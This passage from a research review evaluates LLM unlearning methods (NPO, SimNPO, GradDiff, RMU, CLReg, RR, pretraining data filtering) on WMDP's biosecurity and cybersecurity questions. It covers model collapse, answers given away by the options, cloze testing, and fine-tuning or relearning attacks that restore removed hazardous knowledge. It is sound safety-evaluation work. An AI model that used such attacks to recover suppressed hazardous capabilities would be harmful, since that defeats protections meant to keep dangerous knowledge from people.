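Results vary far more between reruns of the methods that lower the likelihood of forget texts. The next table covers only Zephyr-7B, so the base model cannot explain the differences. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, worked only on cybersecurity. Pan and Wang trained separate models for the two subjects, and the table shows results for the biosecurity models. The rows for Dang's team and the NPO row for Pan and Wang use a KL retain loss, which penalises the model for changing its predictions on retain texts.

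| Method | Team | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Dang and colleagues | 28.8 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
| NPO | Tang and Khanna | – | 33.1 | 53.1 |
| NPO | Pan and Wang | 25.0 | – | 23.6 |
| NPO | Liao and colleagues | 26.6 | – | 23.2 |
| SimNPO | Dang and colleagues | 26.5 | 27.1 | 55.9 |
| SimNPO | Tang and Khanna | – | 28.9 | 52.6 |
| GradDiff | Tang and Khanna | – | 26.2 | 48.6 |
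| GradDiff | Pan and Wang | 25.5 | – | 24.7 |
| GradDiff | Liao and colleagues | 24.0 | – | 26.9 |

Three teams find that NPO lowers accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions to near chance. One team's model keeps nearly all its general knowledge, but the other two teams' models lose all of theirs. Those two models have slightly better forget scores, so you can't see the damage from forget scores alone.

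Pan and Wang's models collapsed even with a retain loss. Plain gradient ascent left Llama at 24.8% on MMLU, and adding ordinary training on retain texts raised the score only to 26.8%. Of the six Zephyr models they trained with gradient ascent or NPO, five had exactly the same first-round score on the cybersecurity questions, 26.57% (528 of 1,987 correct). These five had probably collapsed too, giving the same letter to every question.

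The weight on the retain loss is a likely cause of the collapse. Dang and colleagues tried weights from 5 to 100, and the setting that best balanced forgetting against retention for NPO with the KL loss used 50. Pan and Wang tried weights only up to 10. They probably didn't train too aggressively, since their highest learning rate was a fifth of the one Dang and colleagues used. The retain texts also differed. Pan and Wang used Wikidata, a database of structured facts, which may do less than Wikipedia articles to protect a model's use of ordinary prose. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the collapse.

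Dang and colleagues succeeded with SimNPO at a β of 0.1, losing only about two points of MMLU, so a small β may not be enough to explain why SimNPO does poorly elsewhere. A strong enough retain loss can apparently preserve the model's general ability.

But these models are less robust than their MMLU scores suggest. When Dang and colleagues put a forget-set phrase into one wrong option, NPO's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 25.2% and SimNPO's from 55.9% to 33.7%. With a different retain loss, based on squared differences between log-probabilities, NPO scored higher on the altered questions, at 44.3%, and SimNPO lower, at 29.4%. RMU scored 52.7%, well above all four of these models. Adding noise to the retain activations during training raised the first NPO model's accuracy to 48.1% and barely changed its forget score. Dang and colleagues did not test these models on free writing, where Fan and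 colleagues had found NPO's worst damage.

GradDiff reaches chance level on WMDP in every rerun and always does substantial harm, from a loss of about 10 MMLU points in Tang and Khanna's run to complete collapse in two others.

### A contrastive term added to existing methods

Tang and Khanna ran NPO, SimNPO and GradDiff as baselines for CLReg, an extra loss that can be added to any of them. It compares three activations, each averaged over a text and scaled to length one: z_f from a forget text, z_f⁺ from a slightly altered version of the same text, and z_r from a retain text. With s for cosine similarity, the loss is

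L_CL = −2τ · average of log σ([s(z_f, z_f⁺) − s(z_f, z_r)] / τ)

CLReg trains the model to make forget texts resemble their own variants more than they resemble retain texts. Tang and Khanna produce the variants by paraphrasing the text or randomly switching off some of its activations. The training push is strongest when a forget text resembles the retain text more than its own variant, and the setting τ controls how soon the push fades as this reverses. If τ is 0.5, a forget text whose similarity to its variant exceeds its similarity to the retain text by 1 gets a push 24% as strong as one whose two similarities are equal. RMU moves forget texts towards a random direction, whereas CLReg only moves them away from the retain texts.

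Tang and Khanna prove that one such step makes a forget activation less similar to the retain activation it is compared with. Their experiments use 32 retain texts at once, and in that case the proof requires a further condition, which held in 94% of the updates they logged. They also assume that the step changes the activation directly, whereas real training can change it only through weights that also affect other texts.

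Adding the CLReg term to SimNPO lowered its WMDP cybersecurity accuracy from 28.9% to 26.0%, with MMLU almost unchanged at 52.2%. The drop in cybersecurity accuracy is just large enough to be significant in an unpaired test. NPO's fell from 33.1% to 31.8%, which is within sampling error, and Tang and Khanna also halved its retain weight when they added CLReg. For GradDiff, the benefit was in general knowledge, where MMLU rose from 48.6% to 53.0%. Two other base methods stayed above 35% on cybersecurity with or without CLReg.

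Tang and Khanna conclude that SimNPO with CLReg nearly matches RMU, with an overall score of 0.674 against 0.677. They did not train RMU for this comparison but took its 28.2% and 57.1% from the public release, to avoid tuning a competitor themselves. Their score is the harmonic mean of two numbers:

score = 2FM / (F + M), with F = (44.0 − cybersecurity accuracy) / 19

Here M is MMLU accuracy as a fraction. One point of cybersecurity accuracy changes F by 0.053, while one point of MMLU changes M by 0.01. SimNPO with CLReg is 2.2 points better than RMU on cybersecurity, which is within sampling error, but 4.9 points worse on MMLU, which is far outside it. The released RMU model had also unlearned biology. RMU therefore looks clearly better here, despite the near-tie.

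### Stopping point and tuning

Tang and Khanna's experiments on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, show how much training length can matter. They first trained a model with CLReg and a retain loss for five epochs (passes through the data), without any forget loss, and then ran ordinary SimNPO for ten. The overall score was 0.771, compared with 0.688 for SimNPO alone. But SimNPO alone reached 0.734 when trained for all 15 epochs, so more than half of the apparent gain came from longer training. For NPO, the extra epochs raised the score only from 0.648 to 0.654, while starting with CLReg raised it to 0.704.

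Pan and Wang found that raising the learning rate steadily lowered WMDP accuracy but also reduced general ability. A team that stops training as soon as WMDP accuracy reaches 25% will publish different results for the same method than one that stops when MMLU begins to fall.

The best settings also change from one set of texts to another. In Tang and Khanna's work on MUSE, the copyright benchmark, GradDiff's best forget weight was 0.01 for books and 1 for news articles, with the same base model. SimNPO's β was 1 for books, 0.05 for news and 1.5 on TOFU. A baseline could easily be weak because its settings were borrowed from another benchmark.

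Even within one laboratory, a baseline's score can vary by almost as much as a new method's reported gain. Plain SimNPO on the smaller of Tang and Khanna's two main TOFU models scored 0.713 in their main results, 0.688 when they started from a public checkpoint, and 0.724 in a further set of runs. That is a range of 0.036, compared with CLReg's gain of 0.041 over SimNPO on WMDP.

The form of the forget texts is the best supported of these causes, because Xu and colleagues compared five sets of forget texts using the same methods and base model. The evidence for the role of the retain loss comes mostly from comparisons between laboratories that also differed in other ways.

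### Which claims hold up

The original claims for NPO and SimNPO are based on results on TOFU, so the reruns on WMDP test whether those claims hold on a harder task. GradDiff usually appears as a baseline, and its entry explains what its retain loss is for.

| Method | Original claim | Reruns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Near-chance WMDP scores for about one point of MMLU on Zephyr | Same result in two other laboratories; usually four or five points of MMLU on Llama; little forgetting with some other forget texts | Holds with WMDP's own forget texts |
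| Adaptive RMU | Better forgetting than earlier methods, at most layers | Level with RMU at layer 7, in a test by the same lead author | Not independently confirmed |
| NPO | Forgets without the collapse of gradient ascent | On Zephyr, MMLU between 23% and 56% | Does not hold reliably on WMDP |
| SimNPO | Forgets more than NPO at similar general ability | Level with NPO in Dang and colleagues' runs; 4.2 points lower on cybersecurity in Tang and Khanna's | Partly supported |
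| GradDiff | Retain loss protects general ability | Near-chance WMDP scores, with MMLU between 25% and 52% | Forgets, but does not protect the model |
| SimNPO with CLReg | Improves on SimNPO and nearly matches RMU | None | Small gain over SimNPO; RMU keeps more general knowledge |

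## What a forget score near 25% means

Researchers aim for 25% because a model without hazardous knowledge should do no better than guessing, provided the questions don't hint at their answers. If the wording of the options does hint at the answer, such a model can score well above 25%, and a model that scores exactly 25% has probably lost something besides the hazardous knowledge.

### Answers that the options give away

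The longest option is correct in 42% of the biosecurity questions according to *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024), and in 46% according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The two teams may have measured length or handled ties differently. Someone who knows no biology can therefore score 17 to 21 points above chance by always picking the longest option.

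Farrell and colleagues worked with Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google that scored 44.0% on these questions, about the same as the longest-option rule. To find out which correct answers reflected knowledge, they presented the options in all 24 possible orders. Gemma got 560 questions right in the original order but only 172 in every order. When they removed the questions and showed only the options, the model still chose correctly in all 24 orders for 39 of the 172, and in at least 20 orders for 72. Options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B" are usually correct in WMDP, and Gemma tended to choose them whatever the other options were.

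Larger models can guess even more answers. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three of them only the options, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the questions, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP was released. The hints are concentrated in particular questions, since all three models were right on the same 405. Three random guessers would all be right on about 20, and three models with these accuracies whose correct answers were unrelated would all be right on about 179.

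Some of these successes may still depend on knowledge. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues that a model's accuracy when it sees only the options does not prove a benchmark is flawed, because the model can choose correctly by legitimate reasoning. One of the 405 questions asks what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate. The correct option is the longest, but it is also the only one that describes the enzyme's function correctly, so a virologist could probably pick it without seeing the question.

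### The robust and cloze subsets

O'Brien and colleagues made two smaller tests that are harder to pass without knowledge. One, the robust subset, drops the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868 multiple-choice questions. Some hints remain, because a question stayed in if at least one model missed it. From the options alone, Llama 3.3 still gets about 34% of the robust subset right, Llama 4 Scout 29% and OLMo 27%, calculated by subtracting the 405 from each model's correct answers.

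The cloze subset changes the format. The model sees the question without any options, and the scoring program computes how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation:

score(a) = (1/|a|) · Σ log π(a_t | question, earlier tokens of a)

Here |a| is the number of tokens in the answer, and the sum runs over those tokens. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Because the options never appear together in the model's input, it cannot choose one by comparing their lengths or picking the one that stands out. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to find 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "Both A and C" as an option, and kept the other 1,076.

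They tested their own 6.9-billion-parameter model and several public ones. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | Robust subset | Cloze subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' model | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.9 | 85.7 | 53.7 | 38.1 |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 66.4 | 87.7 | 56.5 | 45.4 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6 | 87.2 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
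| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

Every model scores lower on the robust subset than on the full set, and lower still on the cloze subset. Llama's margin over chance shrinks from 47 points on the full set to 21 on the cloze subset, which makes it harder to tell a partly unlearned model from a fully unlearned one. It is also unclear how much of the 26-point drop comes from shortcuts, because producing an answer is harder than recognising one, even for a person who has studied the subject.

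### Models that never learned the material

Measuring what ignorance alone would score requires a model that never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several such models after removing text related to biological threats from the training data. They compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms from WMDP's forget texts. Their strong filter discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8 to 9% of the documents. On a labelled test set, the list caught 98% of the hazardous papers. The weak filter was the same for most of training, but in the last stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it rated harmless.

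The filtered models have the same design as the unfiltered one and were trained on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens. Any large difference in their scores should therefore come from the missing documents.

On the full set of biosecurity questions, the strongly filtered model scored 39.9% and the weakly filtered one 41.2%. A model with hardly any of the targeted knowledge thus scores about 40%, 15 points above the 25% that most researchers treat as a sign of ignorance.

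On the 405 guessable questions, the two filtered models scored 49% and 57%, compared with 73% for the unfiltered model. The filters removed between a third and a half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance on these questions, and about half on the robust subset. Many of the questions that O'Brien and colleagues discarded as guessable therefore do test hazardous knowledge, as one would expect from the argument in *Test-Time Reasoners*.

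Lack of practice with exams cannot explain the gap between the unfiltered and weakly filtered models, even if filtering also removed examples of multiple-choice biology exams. O'Brien and colleagues trained both models on nearly 99,000 exam questions from other subjects. Both gained about two points on the robust subset, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

### Scores below the level of ignorance

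The same team applied RR, with and without LAT, to the unfiltered model. They also applied it to the filtered models, which had little hazardous knowledge to remove. The scores come from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, EleutherAI's page describing the released models. EleutherAI is the nonprofit research group that led the work.

| Model | Robust subset | Cloze subset | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
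| Unfiltered, then RR | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 |
| Unfiltered, then RR+LAT | 27.4 | 24.4 | 42.7 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter, then RR | 25.5 | 26.8 | 41.5 |
| Strong filter, then RR | 25.0 | 26.1 | 39.5 |

On the multiple-choice subset, the RR model scores six points lower than the strongly filtered model and so appears to have forgotten more. But on the cloze subset it scores almost five points higher and keeps about a third of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. Sampling error is unlikely to explain either gap. The RR model therefore retains some of the material, even though it scores lower on multiple choice than a model trained on almost none of it.

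The last two rows help explain why. RR lowered the strongly filtered model's multiple-choice score by ten points, to exactly 25%, but did not lower its cloze score. Much of that drop must therefore come from something other than a loss of hazardous knowledge.

The filtered models may have kept some hazardous knowledge that only multiple choice reveals. On the robust subset, the strongly filtered model kept 58% of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. If it had also kept 58% of the margin on the cloze subset, it would have scored about 32% there, not 24%. Hidden knowledge could therefore explain the multiple-choice result only if the model could recognise facts it could not produce. The ten points more probably came from test-taking skill and knowledge of ordinary biology, which lets a model rule out absurd options. Unlearning is not supposed to remove either.

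Another experiment suggests that RR disturbs how a model processes biology. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions about scientific abstracts, then tested the models with the relevant abstract, which contained the answer, in the prompt. The filtered models did well, as an uninformed but competent reader would. The filtered models with RR did much worse. This can be useful for safety, since it may stop a model from explaining hazardous papers it finds with a search tool. But it means the model has lost the ability to read about the subject, which is different from not knowing the facts.

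Many of the published scores in earlier sections are probably also lower than a model that had never learned the material would get. RMU takes Zephyr from 64% to about 30% on the full biosecurity set and Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 70% to about 27%. If a Llama model without that knowledge would score 40%, ignorance would explain about 30 of the 43 points Llama lost, and disruption would explain the other 13. Lowering the score from 35% to 25% would then not be evidence that a method had removed more knowledge. Che and colleagues' unlearning score, which gives full marks for reaching 25%, would count that disruption as unlearning.

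The 40% figure comes from only one family of models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They are also weaker than Llama, scoring about 45% on MMLU compared with Llama's 64%. A stronger model would probably be better at using hints in the options, so its score without hazardous knowledge could be higher than 40%. Measuring this for Llama would require retraining it on filtered data.

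RMU's answers on Gemma-2B also suggest disruption. Farrell and colleagues found that the model chose option A on 62% of the biosecurity questions after RMU, up from 25% before. A model without the knowledge that used hints such as option length would spread its answers over the four letters, because the longest option is not always in the same place.

### A floor of about 30% for cybersecurity

On the cybersecurity questions, even ideal unlearning should leave a model's score above 25%, because some of the questions are harmless. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) examined a sample of 128 and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge, including questions about which command changes a file's permissions and what compresses files. A model that has lost only dangerous knowledge should still answer these 20 as well as before.

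Their model, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% on the cybersecurity questions before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, its score would be

(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 ≈ 0.30

Easley and Farquhar consider this estimate low, because the harmless questions tend to be easier than the rest. If the model answered all 20 harmless questions correctly, the result would be (27 + 20)/128, or about 37%. The sample is small, so the true share of harmless questions could plausibly be from 10 to 23%, which moves the 30% estimate to between 28 and 33%. The estimate also assumes that the model gets no help from hints on the other 108 questions, and any such help would raise the floor.

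Easley and Farquhar's own method, LIRA, trains a model to represent a hazardous question internally as if it were a harmless one. Its final accuracy was 37%, the top of their target range. This is weak evidence that LIRA removed only the dangerous knowledge, because they continued training until accuracy fell below 38%. A model with 58% accuracy on the harmless questions and 33% on the dangerous ones would also score 37%. Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that LIRA may only prevent the model from expressing dangerous knowledge, and that it does not stop someone who can train the model further.

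The floor depends on the model. For Zephyr, which starts at 44%, the first calculation gives 28% and the second again gives 37%. RMU's published 28.2% is at the bottom of this range, and ELM's 27.2% and KUDA's 26.8% are slightly below it. None of the three is far enough from 28% to show that the method removed harmless knowledge, but none leaves room for improvement. A method that lowers Zephyr's score from 28% to 25% has more likely damaged basic computing knowledge than removed the remaining dangerous knowledge.

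Another reason to expect scores above 25% is that the forget texts may not cover every question. *SHRED* (2026) reports that 92.9% of the correct answers to WMDP's biosecurity questions, but only 46.1% of those to its cybersecurity questions, contain a word of at least seven characters that also occurs in the forget texts. If a shared word meant that the forget texts covered the question, and unlearning removed only what they cover, Zephyr's cybersecurity score would fall to about 35%.

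A shared word is a crude sign of coverage. According to the paper, many of the matches are coincidental, which would make real coverage even lower. But word matching also misses short answers such as command names, which are common in cybersecurity. Still, RMU's 28% is well below 35%, so RMU probably affects computing knowledge that isn't in its training texts.

### Whether the knowledge is gone

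A low score can mean that the model has lost the knowledge or only that it no longer uses it. Li and colleagues' evidence for loss was that linear probes did little better than chance on the CUT model. But a model without the knowledge would still have represented which option was longest or most detailed, and a probe able to read that from the activations would have scored well above 25%. The probes' near-chance scores therefore suggest either that CUT had scrambled even these simple clues or that the probes could not read them. In both cases, the scores are weak evidence about what the weights still contain.

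Relearning is a more direct test. O'Brien and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that at most a few hundred training steps consistently undo existing protections. Relearning from two texts restored most of Zephyr's biosecurity score after gradient ascent, and fine-tuning attacks brought Llama with RMU back to an average of 65%.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compares many methods on four models and gives each the same amount of further training. Starting near chance, RMU on Zephyr regained 28 points, one of the two largest recoveries. On three of the four models, the methods that looked best before this training tended to regain the most. This fits the idea that methods such as RMU mainly block access to knowledge that is still in the weights.

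A rising score can also come from general repair. In the same study, further training after gradient ascent raised Zephyr's score on hazardous questions by 17 points, but it also raised its accuracy on general questions from 26% to 55%. Gradient ascent had damaged the whole model, and the training partly repaired it, so the higher hazardous score is weak evidence that Zephyr had kept hazardous knowledge specifically. GradDiff also ruined Zephyr, and the model did not recover. A model in that state is useless, though it may look more secure than one treated with RMU.

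Multiple-choice scores can also rise because the model regains its skill at the multiple-choice format. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that fine-tuning restored accuracy to the original model's level when answers were scored by the probability of their letter, but not when they were scored by the probability of their text. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore be a renewed ability to match answers with letters.

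*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines individual cybersecurity questions after an attack on unlearned models. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, but in one of the other seven. This suggests that the attack partly restored the models' habit of choosing detailed answers. With only 28 questions, though, the difference could easily be due to chance.

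O'Brien and colleagues found clearer examples in their filtered models. Perturbing the models' activations raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but had no such effect on the cloze subset. The team suspects that the perturbation brought out general strategies for answering exam questions. They also trained filtered models on rewritten biology papers full of false statements, expecting this to lower the scores further, but it often raised them. False papers cannot teach correct facts, so the models had probably become better at exploiting the form of the questions.

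Results from the filtered models suggest that exam skill can raise a score from 25% to about 40% on the full biosecurity set without hazardous knowledge. Large models score 50 to 55% when they see only the answer options, though their knowledge of biology probably helps. Llama with RMU averaged 65% after fine-tuning, well above both levels, so unlearning must have left much of the knowledge intact. The 50% that Zephyr with RMU reached after training on two texts is less conclusive. TAR's average of 35% after attacks could come entirely from exam skill, although some individual attacks raised the score much higher.

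The filtered models also show how slowly a model acquires knowledge it never had. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the targeted biology texts, as measured on both the multiple-choice and cloze subsets. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of existing methods applied after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid RR, with or without LAT. Wikipedia articles are unlikely to have taught the RR models that much specialist virology, so the models must have kept some of it.

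A model that resists this much training is not permanently safe, because any model can eventually learn a subject from good texts. Three hundred million tokens is only 0.06% of the filtered models' original training data. Filtering also requires a developer to train a model from scratch, and UNDO tries to reduce the amount of training needed.

The ordinary forget score cannot predict how quickly a model will relearn. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares models with nearly identical forget scores and similar losses on Wikitext, half of them trained with an added component called MCU. After the same further training, the models with MCU had recovered less knowledge on both datasets. Matching the starting scores gives a fairer comparison than measuring how much each model's score rises, because a model that starts lower has more room to rise.

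### How to read a published score

The table gives the most likely reading of several combinations of results. It assumes that the original model scored clearly above chance on every test and that the scoring program compared the four answer letters. "General ability" means performance on both MMLU and a test of written answers.

| Forget score | Other results | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
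| About 25%, either subject | General ability much lower | The model is broken, and the score says little about hazardous knowledge |
| About 25%, biosecurity | General ability intact, cloze clearly above 25% | The model still has some of the knowledge but cannot use it to choose a letter |
| About 25%, biosecurity | General ability intact, cloze about 25% | The model shows no knowledge in either format, but has probably lost exam skill or ordinary biology as well |
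| About 30%, biosecurity | General ability intact, cloze about 25% | Same as the row above; the extra five points are not evidence of remaining hazardous knowledge |
| About 40%, biosecurity | General ability intact, cloze about 25% | The pattern of a model that never learned the material |
| About 25%, cybersecurity | General ability intact | The model has probably lost some harmless computing knowledge too |
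| About 30%, cybersecurity | General ability intact | Close to what ideal removal would leave, though the model may have kept some dangerous knowledge and lost some harmless knowledge |

On the cloze subset, "clearly above 25%" means above about 28%, because a model that guesses at random can score that high through sampling error alone. A cloze score near 25% is also weaker evidence for a model that started at 36% than for one that started at 46%, because it reflects a smaller drop.

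A biosecurity score below about 22.6% is lower than random guessing would usually produce. A model that always picks the same letter can score that low, but its average score over all 24 orders of the answer options is exactly 25%.

If the score stays below 25% in every order of the answer options, the model is avoiding the correct answers, so it must be able to tell them apart from the others. Farrell and colleagues produced something similar on a single question about bats and antibiotic resistance. They strongly suppressed one component of Gemma's activations that normally responds to text about evolution and adaptation. The model went from more than 99% confidence in the correct option to more than 99% confidence in a particular wrong one, which would not be expected if it simply didn't know the answer. It was wrong in 19 of the 24 orders.

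When the model has to write out its answer, a score below 25% more often comes from refusals or gibberish.

None of the results in the table can establish that the knowledge is gone. For an open-weight model, the important test is how fast it relearns the subject compared with a similar model that never learned it. Testing on the cloze subset as well as multiple choice helps separate recovered knowledge from recovered skill at answering multiple-choice questions.
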